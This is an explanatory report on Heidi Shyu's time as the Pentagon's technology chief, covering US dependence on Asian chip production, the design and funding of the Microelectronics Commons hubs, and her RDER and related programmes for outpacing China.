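# Heidi Shyu on Technology Competition with China, Microelectronics and the Microelectronics Commons

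## The Pentagon's technology chief and its dependence on Asian chips, 2021–2023

Heidi Shyu is a Taiwanese-born American engineer who served as US under secretary of defense for research and engineering, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, from July 2021 to January 2025. During her term, the US government treated China as its main military and technological rival and had begun to worry about where its chips came from. American companies design many of the world's most valuable chips, but factories in Asia make most of them. Shyu believed the armed forces needed a secure domestic supply. Her office used money from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 to set up the Microelectronics Commons, a $2 billion network of regional hubs that helps turn laboratory chip designs into prototypes. The Pentagon usually uses the word "microelectronics", which covers chips (semiconductors) and the very small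 electronic parts and assemblies built from them.

### Shyu's career and office

Shyu was born in Taipei in 1953 and studied mathematics in Canada and electrical engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles. She worked for the defence companies Hughes Aircraft, Grumman and Litton, and then for many years at Raytheon, where she ran work on radar, fighter-aircraft sensors and unmanned aircraft. She chaired the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board from 2005 to 2008. From 2011 to January 2016 she was the Army's acquisition chief, responsible for buying its equipment.

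The Pentagon's chief technology officer has less control than the title suggests. In April 2022, at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense's Posture* (2022), Shyu listed what she oversaw: the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research; the missile defence and space development agencies; the centre that manages test ranges; and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings in commercial technology. An official biography from 2024, NDIA's *The Honorable Heidi Shyu*, gives a shorter list, with DARPA, the Missile Defense Agency and the department's laboratories. When a senator asked how many projects her organisation ran, she could not give a number because the work was spread across the department. She said there were more than 700 programmes in AI alone.

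Shyu's means of changing where chips came from were research money and prototypes. Shyu (2023), in *Statement of the Honorable Heidi Shyu*, told a House subcommittee that her office finds and tests prototypes, then hands the best to programmes overseen by acquisition officials in the armed services and under William LaPlante, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. Those officials were responsible for buying weapons in quantity, and the Commerce Department controlled the large subsidies for chip factories.

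### How a chip is made, and where

The House Science Committee (2023) divided chip production into three stages: design, fabrication, and a combined stage of assembly, testing and packaging. In design, engineers use specialised software to lay out and simulate a circuit, producing a set of files. A factory, called a fab, then builds the circuit in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon or another semiconductor. It repeatedly projects patterns onto the wafer with light, etches them and adds material. Finally, a packaging plant cuts the wafer into chips, mounts, connects and encloses each one for use in a device, and tests the finished part.

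Some companies do all of this themselves. Others, such as Nvidia and Qualcomm, only design chips and send the files to a foundry, which makes chips that other organisations have designed. The foundry may then send the wafers to a packaging company in a third country. Fabrication is the hardest stage to move. According to *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026*, a fab can cost billions of dollars and take several years to build, and the air in its clean rooms must have a thousand times fewer particles than the air in a hospital operating theatre.

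The Commerce Department estimated how much of each activity takes place inside the United States in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Assessment of the Status of the Microelectronics Industrial Base* (2023):

| Activity | Share carried out in the United States |
|---|---|
| Research and development | 47% |
| Design | 27% |
| Fabrication | 12% |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | under 2% |

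US-based companies nevertheless took about half of the world's chip revenue. The gap between the US shares of revenue and production is widest in packaging. Plants in Taiwan, China, South Korea and Malaysia packaged an estimated 85% of the chips that US-based companies sold, and those in Taiwan and China alone packaged nearly half. A new fab in Arizona does little for security of supply if its wafers must then go to Asia for packaging.

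Production of the most advanced chips is even more concentrated. According to Stanford University's figures for 2024, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which also has plants outside Taiwan, had 90% of the world's advanced chip manufacturing and over 60% of all contract manufacturing. In 2026, CIO Dive reported on congressional testimony by Asad Ramzanali, a technology policy director at Vanderbilt University. He said that before the CHIPS Act, TSMC's plants in Taiwan produced almost 90% of advanced logic chips, which include the processors used to train AI models, and the United States produced none. By the end of the Biden administration, the United States was on track to have 28% of advanced capacity by 2032.

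### The argument from dependence

Shyu's case for domestic chips has to be pieced together from her testimony and from remarks she made at Arizona State University in November 2022. It starts with the need for chips in weapons. Her superior, the defense secretary Lloyd Austin, made this point most directly in *Statement by Secretary of Defense Lloyd J. Austin III* (2022), urging Congress to pay for chip manufacturing because present and future weapons depend on "a steady, secure supply of microelectronics". This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish which chips they need. *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024), a National Academies study that Congress requested, describes demand for old types of chip to keep existing equipment running, custom chips with high security, and the newest commercial processors for data centres. TSMC's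 90% share is relevant to the newest processors, but it is a poor measure of how exposed a missile designed twenty years ago is.

In *Statement of Honorable Heidi Shyu* (2022), Shyu told senators that 70% of the world's microelectronics came from Asia. She did not say whether the figure measured units, capacity or sales, and "Asia" here includes Japan and South Korea, both US treaty allies, as well as Taiwan and China. In her 2023 statement, she gave no figure for dependence and asked for more money to speed up access to state-of-the-art chips.

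In 2022, Shyu cited the chip shortage during the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence that this supply could fail. The shortage shows that chips can run short and that the consequences spread widely. It is weaker evidence for moving production home, since fabs in Texas also stopped during the shortage, when a winter storm hit the state in February 2021. Such a shortage is a reason to have spare capacity in several places. A war over Taiwan would be a much better reason to have some of that capacity in America.

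In Arizona, Shyu concluded, "We need a secure supply chain, from within the U.S. – that's No. 1," according to ASU News' *Defense under secretary visits ASU MacroTechnology Works*. She also described a "valley of death" between laboratory research and large-scale fabrication, where promising technologies stall because nobody pays for the next step. Onshoring, or moving production into the United States, is a separate problem from rescuing laboratory inventions. A country could bring home a great deal of ordinary chip production without helping a single university invention, or help those inventions without bringing production home.

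The most alarming comparison at the Arizona meeting came from Representative Ruben Gallego, who said that Russia was taking chips out of old washing machines for its weapons and that the United States was "not far from that situation". The comparison goes too far, because the United States and its partners had cut Russia off from its foreign suppliers, whereas the governments of Taiwan and South Korea want to keep selling to the United States, which also has its own fabrication industry.

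Lisa Porter, who was deputy in the office Shyu later led during the first Trump administration, doubted that dependence on Asian chips justified subsidies. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, she testified in 2021 that the supply chain was so sprawling that subsidies would be hard to target, and that the government should first try other ways of reducing the threats. During Porter's time, the Pentagon had moved away from its "trusted foundry" approach, which relied on approved suppliers for secure chips. Her objection is strongest for threats other than a cut in supply.

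### Blockade, Chinese parts and lost designs

People often mean different dangers by "dependence on Asian chips," and a domestic fab addresses some of them better than others.

A Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan would stop good chips from arriving. Domestic production directly reduces this risk, provided that it includes packaging and materials. The companies that answered the Bureau of Industry and Security's survey worried about domestic sources of bare wafers, gases and wet chemicals, and the United States imports much of its purest sulfuric acid and isopropyl alcohol. Domestic production also takes years to build. Because the armed forces buy chips in small volumes, a stockpile of finished chips might protect them sooner, but it would not help the civilian economy or supply chips that are not yet designed.

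Chinese parts inside American weapons raise different concerns, namely what the chips contain and whether China will keep selling them. The Pentagon had trouble identifying these risks. Dev Shenoy, who led microelectronics work in Shyu's office, told an industry symposium that existing tools could not determine which third-party sites a given chip passes through. Shenoy (2022) described a new tool, AMARO, meant to map a part's whole life cycle, check a weapon's parts list and estimate the effect on the Pentagon if one country invaded another. Without such information, a contractor can keep buying a questionable part when a sound American one is available.

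Price makes this worse, because manufacturing in the United States may cost 30 to 45% more than elsewhere, by the Bureau of Industry and Security's estimate. The bureau also expected Chinese overcapacity to threaten the survival of American and allied makers of the older types of chip on which national security uses depend. Domestic production therefore helps against Chinese parts only when combined with tracing, testing and purchasing rules that make contractors use domestic chips.

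Ordering chips from abroad also risks the loss of American designs. A foundry needs a chip's design files to make it, so an American company that uses a foreign foundry has to hand over some of what it knows. Using a domestic fab avoids sending the files abroad, but they can still be stolen from the designer's own computers. Michael Brown, then director of the Defense Innovation Unit, told the April 2022 hearing that the Chinese government had stolen plans for American weapons. When a senator raised Chinese hacking of small defence suppliers, Brown called these suppliers the "soft underbelly" and recommended basic cybersecurity, such as keeping software patched.

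Shyu's "No. 1" is therefore strongest as a response to a blockade. It only partly addresses the problem of Chinese parts, and it addresses the theft of designs even less.

### Where chips stood among her priorities

In February 2022 Shyu's office named 14 critical technology areas, the Pentagon's official list of technologies to which research money and attention go first. She sorted them by how the department should obtain them:

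- "Seed areas of emerging opportunity": biotechnology, quantum science, future wireless technology and advanced materials.
- "Effective commercial adoption areas": trusted AI and autonomy, integrated networks, microelectronics, space technology, renewable energy, advanced computing and software, and human-machine interfaces.
- "Defense-specific technologies": directed energy (lasers, for example), hypersonics, and integrated sensing and cyber.

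Microelectronics and trusted AI were in the same group, among technologies that companies develop for civilian customers and that the Pentagon, in Shyu's account, could adopt quickly. Brown counted 11 of the 14 as commercial, which matches the total of the seed and adoption areas. This classification creates a problem for chips that it does not create for software, for example, because buying the best commercial chips in 2022 mostly meant buying from Taiwan. Shyu wanted commercial technology and a domestic source, but the market did not then offer both for the most advanced chips.

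One programme, State-of-the-Art Heterogeneous Integrated Packaging (SHIP), tried to bring the two together. "Heterogeneous" means that a single package holds several kinds of chip. Processors and memory are best made by different processes, so one piece of silicon cannot hold both. Designers instead place small specialised chips, or chiplets, side by side on a connecting layer called an interposer, which moves data between them faster and with less energy than the wiring of a circuit board. This lets the Pentagon combine a commercial processor with a small chip made for a military purpose, without paying for a complete custom design.

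SHIP paid American companies for prototypes of such packages, Intel for digital chips and Qorvo for radio-frequency ones. Shyu said of the work that the pendulum was swinging back to domestic production. SHIP targeted packaging, the stage where the American share was smallest, at under 2%. But prototypes only show that a company can make something, and the American share would have to grow a lot for production to return to the United States.

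### Too small a customer

An older objection to the whole enterprise is that the Pentagon buys too few chips to influence the industry. According to the National Academies, the Pentagon and NASA bought every integrated circuit that American companies produced in 1961 and 1962, and still bought 72% in 1965. Commercial demand then grew so fast that military orders lost their influence over leading-edge chips during the 1970s. By the time of the Bureau of Industry and Security's survey, aerospace, defence and cars together made up less than 15% of the chip market.

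The National Academies accept the objection almost entirely. Leading companies do not seek the Pentagon's business and sometimes avoid it, because its orders are small, its programmes slow, and its security and export rules burdensome. The Academies' committee also thought foreign-owned companies might well keep making the most advanced chips offshore for the foreseeable future. It advised the Pentagon to become a "fast follower" by letting commercial companies lead and then being the first military in the world to put each new generation of chips into its equipment. Brown had used nearly the same phrase at the 2022 hearing. The committee counted SHIP among the projects that were steps in this direction.

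The committee's findings on security rules are more awkward for Shyu's argument. Pentagon policy already barred the use of many advanced chips because foreign companies made them abroad. For these chips, the department's problem was less that it relied on Taiwan than that it couldn't use them, and concern over the supply chain was pushing it years behind the commercial state of the art. The committee wanted it to accept more risk. Strictly waiting for secure domestic sources could leave American forces with worse chips than their opponents have.

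Still, a buyer with little influence over the market can have some over research. In 1987 the government joined 14 chip companies in a consortium called SEMATECH, to recover ground lost to Japan in manufacturing technology. DARPA administered $500 million of public money over five years, the companies matched it, and by the mid-1990s American producers had regained market share. That share counted sales by companies with American headquarters, wherever their factories were. The share of world chip manufacturing located in the United States fell from 37% in 1990 to 12% three decades later.

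The committee recommended that the Pentagon invest in "leap-ahead" chip technologies, including prototyping and testing, and work with other agencies to give university researchers and start-ups access to advanced facilities. Shyu's office already had the power to do this. Oddly, the committee suggested that the acquisition office, rather than hers, should lead a long-term research agenda for new materials and devices. It also found that the department had no overarching microelectronics strategy, so services and programme offices seemed to be working on chips without coordinating.

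## How the Microelectronics Commons was designed and its hubs chosen, 2022–2023

### Coleman's idea and the two laws

The idea of giving chip researchers shared access to factory equipment predated Shyu's time in office. In the Department of Defense's *DOD Aims to Close Gap in Bringing U.S. Tech Innovation to Market*, Victoria Coleman, who later became chief scientist of the Air Force, traced it to a meeting at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory about seven years before the programme began, when she worked at the University of California, Berkeley. She was surprised when leading academics told her that they could not prove their early chip research in American facilities and had to go to Asia.

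Her example was a Stanford researcher in neuromorphic computing, which imitates the brain to save energy. He could make only a handful of his devices locally. To prove the idea he needed hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, so he had them made in Asia. "Device" here probably means a single circuit element, millions of which can fit on one chip. If so, he needed factory-quality manufacturing more than a large number of chips.

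Coleman's example suggests a gap in American facilities, but it doesn't establish her conclusion that the United States depended on "China and our adversaries" to prove its inventions. The Pentagon's account places the researcher's manufacturer only in "Asia", which could mean Taiwan or South Korea, and Coleman mentioned relying on allies as another option.

She developed the idea further at DARPA. The agency paid the Institute for Defense Analyses to study earlier partnerships between government and industry, to inform what the contract called a "Microelectronics Commons Infrastructure" (Peña, Slusarczuk, Mandelbaum et al., 2021). DARPA also asked which American facilities could make prototypes. Lawrence Berkeley and other national laboratories offered theirs in the Department of Energy's *DOE Multi-Laboratory Response to DARPA RFI* (2021).

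Coleman also worked with congressional staff to get the idea into the chip legislation. The annual defence act of January 2021, enacted six months before Shyu took office, said that the defence secretary "may" set up a national network to help move chip inventions from laboratory to fabrication. In December 2021 Congress changed "may" to "shall". It also required a competition and, as far as practicable, a geographical spread of winners, as the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 4653* records. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided the money.

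### Shyu's plan

Shyu's job was to turn this instruction into a programme. On 24 February 2022 her office published a request for information about a "Microelectronics Commons", a network of regional hubs where researchers could make prototypes. Her office invited comments from universities, start-ups, government laboratories, defence contractors and chip manufacturers. According to SSTI (2022), an organisation that follows regional innovation policy, they had until 5 April to send responses of up to ten pages, which the Pentagon would not publish.

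Defense News' *Pentagon wants to bolster domestic microelectronics base with new innovation network* (2022) attributed the concept to a team led by Shyu from several parts of the department, leaving out Coleman. The two accounts are compatible if Coleman had the general idea and Shyu's team worked out the version that the Pentagon presented to industry.

In the request, Shyu's office said companies developing new chips struggled because of limited access to facilities, expensive design licences, a shortage of hardware engineers and the cost of prototypes. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon planning innovation hubs to boost microelectronics development* quotes the office's conclusion that the number of American hardware start-ups had "dropped significantly" and that foreign investment had helped new technologies move offshore.

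Existing American fabs had good reasons to turn such work away. A high-volume fab is very expensive to run and covers its costs by maintaining a high yield, the share of chips that work. Its managers therefore restrict new materials and processes, as the Pentagon acknowledged in a release quoted in Breaking Defense's *For microelectronics, DoD wants 'lab-to-fab' prototyping hubs*. Shyu said in a much more general statement at the launch that microelectronics supported nearly everything the department did, including GPS, radar and communications.

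She gave more details at a virtual event of the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group, while the CHIPS Act was still before Congress. According to Defense Daily's *Shyu Details Her Plan For DoD's Microelectronics*, she wanted to integrate the department's data efforts more closely with existing foundries and start a programme of research partnerships between universities and companies. She said passing the act would greatly help. The Pentagon already had other chip work under way and had requested about $2.3 billion for it in fiscal year 2022.

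In February 2024 Shyu discussed the Commons, her career and the effort to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States with Tim Greeff, founder and president of the National Security Technology Accelerator (NSTXL). According to NSTXL (2024), the Commons would play a "vital role" in that effort. NSTXL manages the consortium through which the Pentagon awards Commons contracts, so it had an interest in presenting the programme favourably. The reference to manufacturing also overstates the programme's scope, since its work stops at prototypes.

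### From lab to fab

Lab-to-fab is the step from a device made in a research laboratory to a prototype made with factory processes. For example, a university team might invent a memory cell that keeps its data without power but is made with a material that no commercial fab allows on its production line.

In the university's clean room, a researcher makes a few cells on a small piece of silicon and adjusts the recipe by hand until some work. Research grants or venture capital pay for this. The result proves the physics is sound but provides little evidence about whether a factory could make the cell.

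The team then goes to a hub. The team needs design software and licensed circuit blocks to connect its cells to the transistors that read and write them. It also has to make the cells on full wafers with equipment closer to a factory's, which is likely to bring new problems. For instance, the material may spread unevenly across a wafer, or a later heating step may damage it. In his February briefing, *DoD Microelectronics Commons*, Shenoy (2023) listed the obstacles that hubs should reduce: licence fees, the price of production and measuring equipment, poor access to fabs, a lack of domestic packaging materials and too few trained staff.

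The work then moves to a core facility, an existing fab or foundry with more capacity than the hub, where nobody can adjust the recipe from one wafer to the next. The core combines the new cells with ordinary silicon circuits in a complete process and runs it repeatedly to measure how many chips work each time. It can also package the chips. This gives the team a factory prototype and some evidence of what production would involve.

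A manufacturer still has to show it can make the chip at the required rate, and somebody has to design the chip into a product or weapon and buy it. In Shenoy's plan, commercial companies and defence programmes pay for these last steps.

The Commons pays for most of the work between the university and that buyer. Hubs spend federal money on equipment, staff and training. They can bring in a core as a partner or pay it a fee for each job. Separate project awards cover running costs such as maintenance and technicians, so the equipment does not stand idle. The government would add staff and machines to existing fabs; Coleman had ruled out paying for new ones.

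Coleman's original plan had about ten hubs working on wafers 200 millimetres across and two cores working on 300-millimetre wafers, which are better suited to commercial production. By 2023 the programme required cores to handle wafers of only 200 millimetres or more for silicon, the size she had expected of hubs, and 100 or more for compound semiconductors such as gallium nitride. A core could still offer larger wafers, but a team whose core used the smaller size might have to rework its process again for a commercial 300-millimetre fab.

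Shenoy expected help with the next step from the National Semiconductor Technology Center, which the Commerce Department was setting up with its own CHIPS Act money. The National Academies warned that the Commerce and Defense departments were running their research separately and would waste part of the investment unless they coordinated. In August 2026 GAO, Congress's audit agency, criticised Commerce for having no detailed plan to re-establish legally required chip research bodies. Commerce's changes to its chip research affected $7.8 billion of the $11 billion that Congress had appropriated for it, according to Manufacturing Dive (2026).

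### Money and contracts

The CHIPS and Science Act gave the Pentagon $2 billion for the network, in five instalments of $400 million for fiscal years 2023 to 2027. Shenoy (2022) told prospective applicants in *DoD Microelectronics Commons* that each instalment would be available only until its fiscal year ended on 30 September. The Pentagon announced the first hub awards on 20 September 2023, ten days before the first instalment expired.

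Shyu's office led the programme but did not write the contracts. These went through S²MARTS, an other transaction agreement that the Crane division of the Naval Surface Warfare Center, a Navy engineering centre in Indiana, had already set up for work on trusted microelectronics and related technologies. Such agreements are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules, which makes it easier for universities and commercial companies to work with the Pentagon. NSTXL managed the S²MARTS consortium, published the calls for proposals and received the responses.

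David Honey, Shyu's deputy, gave Crane much of the credit, saying in the Department of Defense's *DoD's Microelectronics Commons Takes Shape* (2022) that Crane's flexible agreement would make the Commons work. Shenoy presented the design to researchers and companies and became the programme's executive director, and Alison Smith was its technical director. Shyu was responsible for the office, but Honey and Shenoy did much of the work of explaining the programme to the public.

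The use of other transaction agreements followed earlier advice. In 2017 the Potomac Institute, a policy research organisation, compared six chip partnerships in the United States, Europe and Taiwan in its *Consortia Analysis and Recommendations Trade Study*. The study recommended these agreements for all such research, and a budget of $200–300 million a year for ten years. The Commons received a similar total, but over five years.

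The Pentagon expected the hubs to support themselves when their five-year awards ended. Coleman had imagined a facility run as a business, charging professors, start-ups and large companies different rates, with the government perhaps still paying 10%. Five years looks optimistic given the history of comparable bodies. IMEC, a Belgian chip research centre with many industrial customers, still got about a quarter of its operating money from governments, and that share had been much larger in its early years.

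The Manufacturing USA institutes are a closer comparison. As their own five-year federal funding ran down, only large companies could afford to sustain them. According to the National Academies, those companies could not justify paying for projects that mainly helped smaller firms. A Commons hub could likewise survive on large companies' money without helping the start-ups it was meant to serve.

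### The competition and the eight hubs

The Pentagon opened the competition on 30 November 2022, and more than 900 people attended its information days the following week. By the time the competition closed on 28 February 2023, the Pentagon had received 83 proposals involving 642 organisations. More than 50 specialists from the departments of Defense, Commerce, State and Energy assessed the proposals, according to Breaking Defense's *CHIPS are down* (2023).

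Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary, announced eight winners, one fewer than in Shenoy's plan of the previous October. Together they received $238 million. The leaders and awards below come from the Department of Defense's *DOD Names 8 Locations to Serve as New 'Microelectronics Commons' Hubs* (2023). The last column shows each hub's speciality if its name includes one.

| Hub | Lead body | State | First award | Speciality in the name |
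|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast Regional Defense Technology Hub (NORDTECH) | Research Foundation for the State University of New York | New York | $40.0 million | Defence technology |
| Southwest Advanced Prototyping Hub (SWAP) | Arizona State University | Arizona | $39.8 million | Advanced prototyping |
| Commercial Leap Ahead for Wide Bandgap Semiconductors Hub (CLAWS) | North Carolina State University | North Carolina | $39.4 million | Wide-bandgap semiconductors, which tolerate higher voltages and temperatures than silicon |
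| Silicon Crossroads Microelectronics Commons Hub | Applied Research Institute | Indiana | $32.9 million | None |
| California Defense Ready Electronics and Microdevices Superhub (California DREAMS) | University of Southern California | California | $26.9 million | Electronics and microdevices for defence |
| Midwest Microelectronics Consortium Hub | Midwest Microelectronics Consortium | Ohio | $24.3 million | None |
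| Northeast Microelectronics Coalition Hub | Massachusetts Technology Collaborative | Massachusetts | $19.7 million | None |
| California-Pacific-Northwest AI Hardware Hub | Stanford University | California | $15.3 million | AI hardware |

The hubs differed greatly in size. CLAWS had seven members and Silicon Crossroads had 130, though CLAWS received the larger award. The hubs were also less regional than their names suggest. About half of the roughly 430 memberships belonged to organisations outside the state of the hub's leader, according to Shenoy's *DoD Microelectronics Commons* (November 2023).

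Each hub had to work in at least one of six technical areas, which the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *The Microelectronics Commons* describes briefly:

- Secure edge and internet-of-things computing: small, low-power chips that process data on the battlefield, close to where sensors collect it.
- 5G and 6G: chips for new generations of wireless network.
- AI hardware: fast, energy-efficient and adaptable processors, with the software and test equipment they need.
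- Quantum technology: quantum chips, their materials and ways to measure them.
- Electromagnetic warfare: electronics for detecting, jamming and protecting radio and radar signals.
- Commercial leap-ahead technologies: inventions in which companies currently invest little or nothing.

The last area is the riskiest. Companies may have ignored a technology because nobody has shown that it works in a factory, in which case a prototype could change their minds. But they may have looked at it and seen no market. The National Academies thought partnerships doing research without industry interest or commercial appeal would almost certainly fail to help manufacturing.

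The Stanford-led AI hardware hub received the smallest award, about 6% of the total and well under half of what each of the top three got. The size of the award is weak evidence of how much the Pentagon cared about AI hardware. Hicks said that the sums depended on each hub's needs and existing resources, so Stanford may have needed less new equipment. Other hubs could also work on AI hardware, and these were start-up awards, with project money to follow. Still, the awards give no reason to think the Commons was mainly an AI programme in 2023.

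### Finding a buyer

The programme's designers assumed that new kinds of device were held back by a lack of proof that they worked. Coleman argued that nobody would spend $20 billion on a fab for a device that existed only in theory or in a laboratory. A shared prototyping line lets someone like her Stanford researcher provide that proof. Whether the lack of proof was the main obstacle depends on what happens after the prototype works.

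A chip also needs enough buyers to pay for its development and production, and the Pentagon's orders are usually too small. Commercial companies sometimes spend up to a billion dollars developing a chip and recover the money by selling millions of them. The National Academies found that even an increase in military orders from 10,000 units to 100,000 would not change the economics, and that attempts to pool orders across the government had mostly failed.

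Weapons programmes are also cautious first customers. Long-term military programmes have little tolerance for risk and prefer established technology, according to *Charting the future of chip prototyping*, from the Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California, which leads the California DREAMS hub and has a chip prototyping service, MOSIS 2.0. The institute saw better early prospects in demonstrations for senior officials, which move faster and accept more risk. Such demonstrations can draw some attention to a technology but do not need many chips.

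Hicks answered in September 2023 that the hubs were only part of a larger system. "At the end of that ecosystem are fabs," she said, according to Manufacturing Dive. Those fabs would make the chips, which the Pentagon and allied countries could then buy. Her answer leaves open whether anyone would order enough of them.

Shenoy gave a fuller reply in March 2024 in *DoD's Challenges and Approach to Expanding the National Microelectronics Ecosystem* (Shenoy, 2024), dividing the expected technologies into two groups. Commercial markets would sustain dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. The Pentagon would adapt these to its needs and get them early, at low cost, while companies continued to pay for improvements. The second group consisted of specialised military technologies that no commercial market would support. He presented their low volume as an advantage because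 it would let the Pentagon control and protect the supply chain.

The first half of the reply is convincing where a civilian market exists. If a phone or car manufacturer wants the new memory cell, its orders can pay for the factory and the Pentagon can buy a small share of the output. The second half addresses security but not cost. A fab that makes a few thousand specialised chips a year still has to pay for its machines and staff, so the Pentagon would have to accept high prices or subsidise the line after the prototype was finished.

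In 2022, Shyu's office had proposed making many different technologies in low volumes at the same facilities, which could lower that cost by letting several small customers share equipment that none could afford alone. This is plausible for radio chips, sensors and other parts that older machines can make. It would help much less with the most advanced processors, which cost far more to develop.

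## Shyu's argument for outpacing China, 2023–2024

Shyu presented the Commons to Congress as part of a larger effort to keep American forces ahead of China's. Her fullest account of that effort is her written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee on 15 February 2024 (Shyu 2024, in *Outpacing China*). She explained more of her reasoning in speeches and interviews from July 2023 onwards.

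### Why 1,001 missiles were unnecessary

Shyu began her argument by telling the committee that China alone wanted to remake the international order along authoritarian lines and was increasingly able to do so. She pointed to its advances in nuclear, space and cyberspace capabilities. Two weeks earlier, she had told the Potomac Officers Club's research summit that China was moving rapidly in AI, hypersonic weapons, shipbuilding and space, according to Vergun (2024) in *DOD harnesses science, technology to counter adversaries*. She gave the committee no figures for the speed of these advances, and Vergun reported none from the summit speech.

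Her next premise was that China can outproduce the United States, though the evidence that she put it this way is thin. *This Taiwan-Born Tech Whiz Is Helping US Counter China's Military Advances*, from the Indian news site Editorji, paraphrases her as wanting America's technological lead to offset China's capacity for mass production. It also quotes her telling a 2023 defence industry conference that her job was to be "laser focused on critical technologies to deter and counter China".

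At a National Defense Industrial Association conference on 29 August 2023, Shyu said she was not going to "horse race" with rivals. If an opponent had 1,000 missiles, she did not need 1,001, according to Clark (2023), in *Understanding Warfighter Demands, Emerging Solutions Gives U.S. Edge*. She instead wanted "lower cost, asymmetric ways to close the gap". The purpose was deterrence. Stronger American capabilities would make competitors "think twice" before attacking, as she put it in the Department of Defense's *DoD CTO* (2023).

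The remark about missiles is sound, because the number a country needs depends on the targets it must hit, and an opponent's stockpile is only one influence on that. But the argument also relies on the claims that American technology is better and that the Pentagon can get it to the troops in time. Most of what Shyu said in public during these two years was about the second claim.

### Three valleys of death

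The National Defense Science and Technology Strategy of 2023 set out the Pentagon's plan for moving faster. It had three priorities: the joint mission (what the armed services must do together), fielding new equipment "at speed and scale", and the foundations of research. The strategy said the department must not let useful research "languish in the laboratory".

They also split the familiar valley of death into three. Shyu told the committee that each needed its own remedy, and that the valleys were as much about information as about money. Her testimony matches programmes to them roughly as follows:

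| Valley of death | Main programmes | What they offer |
|---|---|---|
| Lab to prototype | Microelectronics Commons, small-business research awards, DARPA's help for researchers starting companies | Research money, facilities and introductions to investors |
| Prototype to product | Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve (RDER, pronounced "raider") | Field trials and evidence of military usefulness |
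| Product to scale | Replicator, for cheap autonomous systems; Accelerate the Procurement and Fielding of Innovative Technologies (APFIT), for small companies | Money and support for production |

Shyu's best example was an unmanned boat, the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft. RDER, the Navy and the small-business programme developed add-on equipment for it, and RDER then assessed whether it was ready for use. APFIT gave its maker, a small Maryland company, $14.2 million. The company went from one manual production line to eight automated ones and delivered the boat two years sooner. The example shows that the sequence can work, but Shyu chose a case that had succeeded.

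The Commons belongs in the first row because it develops technology only as far as a prototype. Shyu also discussed it with other investments for "decades to come", separately from the equipment she wanted to deliver within three years. A new kind of chip that came out of a hub in 2027 would still have to be built into a weapon, so the Commons could do little for a war in this decade.

To get the chips from prototype to production, Shyu looked to the Office of Strategic Capital, which the Pentagon had set up in December 2022 to attract private investment. It had just gained the power to make loans and was waiting for Congress to fund them. She said the office could "ensure" that Commons prototypes became products made in America. That was too confident, because a loan can pay for a production line, but the borrower has to repay it out of sales, and the loan doesn't guarantee that anyone will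 buy the chips.

The Pentagon committed $2 billion to small-business awards in fiscal year 2022, and the following year customers signed more than $950 million in follow-on research contracts. The programme doesn't pay for these contracts, so they give some idea of how often the Pentagon finds a customer for the technology. Shyu called this measure "crucial, though incomplete". The two sums don't give a success rate, because some of the follow-on contracts may have come from older awards.

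The testimony mostly presents AI as already widespread in the research. DARPA had about 250 active programmes, and 70% of them used or advanced AI "in some fashion". That wording could cover both a project to build an autonomous aircraft and a chemistry project that uses machine learning to sort its data. The figure shows how common AI had become at DARPA, but not how much the agency spent on it. Shyu also said that 58% of the small-business contracts in 2023 went to three fields combined: trusted AI and autonomy, space technology, and integrated sensing and cyber.

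### The fight over RDER

RDER was the programme most closely tied to Shyu and became the main test of her claim that the Pentagon could move faster. It began in 2021, when General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, worried that the armed services were overlooking the combatant commands. The services, such as the Army and Navy, buy equipment and train people, while the combatant commands, such as the one for the Indo-Pacific, direct the fighting. Hicks announced the programme, and Shyu said in a 2024 interview that the idea dated from "when I first walked into the Pentagon", according to Liu's *The Taiwan-born 'tech brain' leading US military's innovation race against PLA*.

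Shyu explained how the process worked in July 2023 at the Aspen Security Forum's *Addressing Today's Threat & Ensuring Tomorrow's Edge*. The defense secretary chose a war scenario, and her office worked out with the Joint Staff and the commands what forces would need to fight it. Companies and laboratories then offered existing prototypes. National Guard troops tried the selected ones for a week and told the makers about problems, such as a device that would break if dropped. The better prototypes went on to a large military exercise, after which a panel of senior officials and commanders decided which should go into production. One Marine liked a prototype so much that he refused to return it and took it on deployment. Shyu saw this as a sign of demand, which it was, but Marines in the field don't control the Marine Corps budget.

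The Pentagon's rapid experimentation fund had money problems from the start. According to Defense News' *Pentagon chief technologist argues case for rapid experimentation fund* (2024), the Pentagon picked 32 projects from more than 200 ideas and asked for $358 million for fiscal year 2023. Congress provided $272 million, enough for 23 projects, and the money arrived about five months into the year. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon wants $450M for RDER tech experiments in fiscal 2025* (2024) reports that the request rose to $687 million for 2024 and fell to $450 million for 2025.

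In October 2022, before the first trials, senators were proposing cuts to RDER because they feared that promising projects would languish, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon's Shyu, LaPlante push to get critical tech into production* (2022). In the summer of 2024, the Senate Appropriations Committee wrote that RDER had "not resulted in accelerated fielding outcomes" and that the committee knew of no significant operational improvements from the programme. Federal News Network reported that the committee wanted to move the money into a new reserve, which could keep funding RDER or pay for more Replicator drones.

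Shyu's office replied that the committee had counted the results too early. Nine of the 23 projects had advanced toward production, the two-year process would not end until 2025, and another 11 projects were due to go before the panel. "Every single undersecretary, every single service" and every command had approved the first four sets of prototypes, she said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon R&D chief defends RDER experimentation initiative after Senate broadside*. One example she could discuss publicly was a mobile system that combines data from many sensors. In March 2024 the Marines expected RDER to bring it into service four years early, and by August the estimate was five years.

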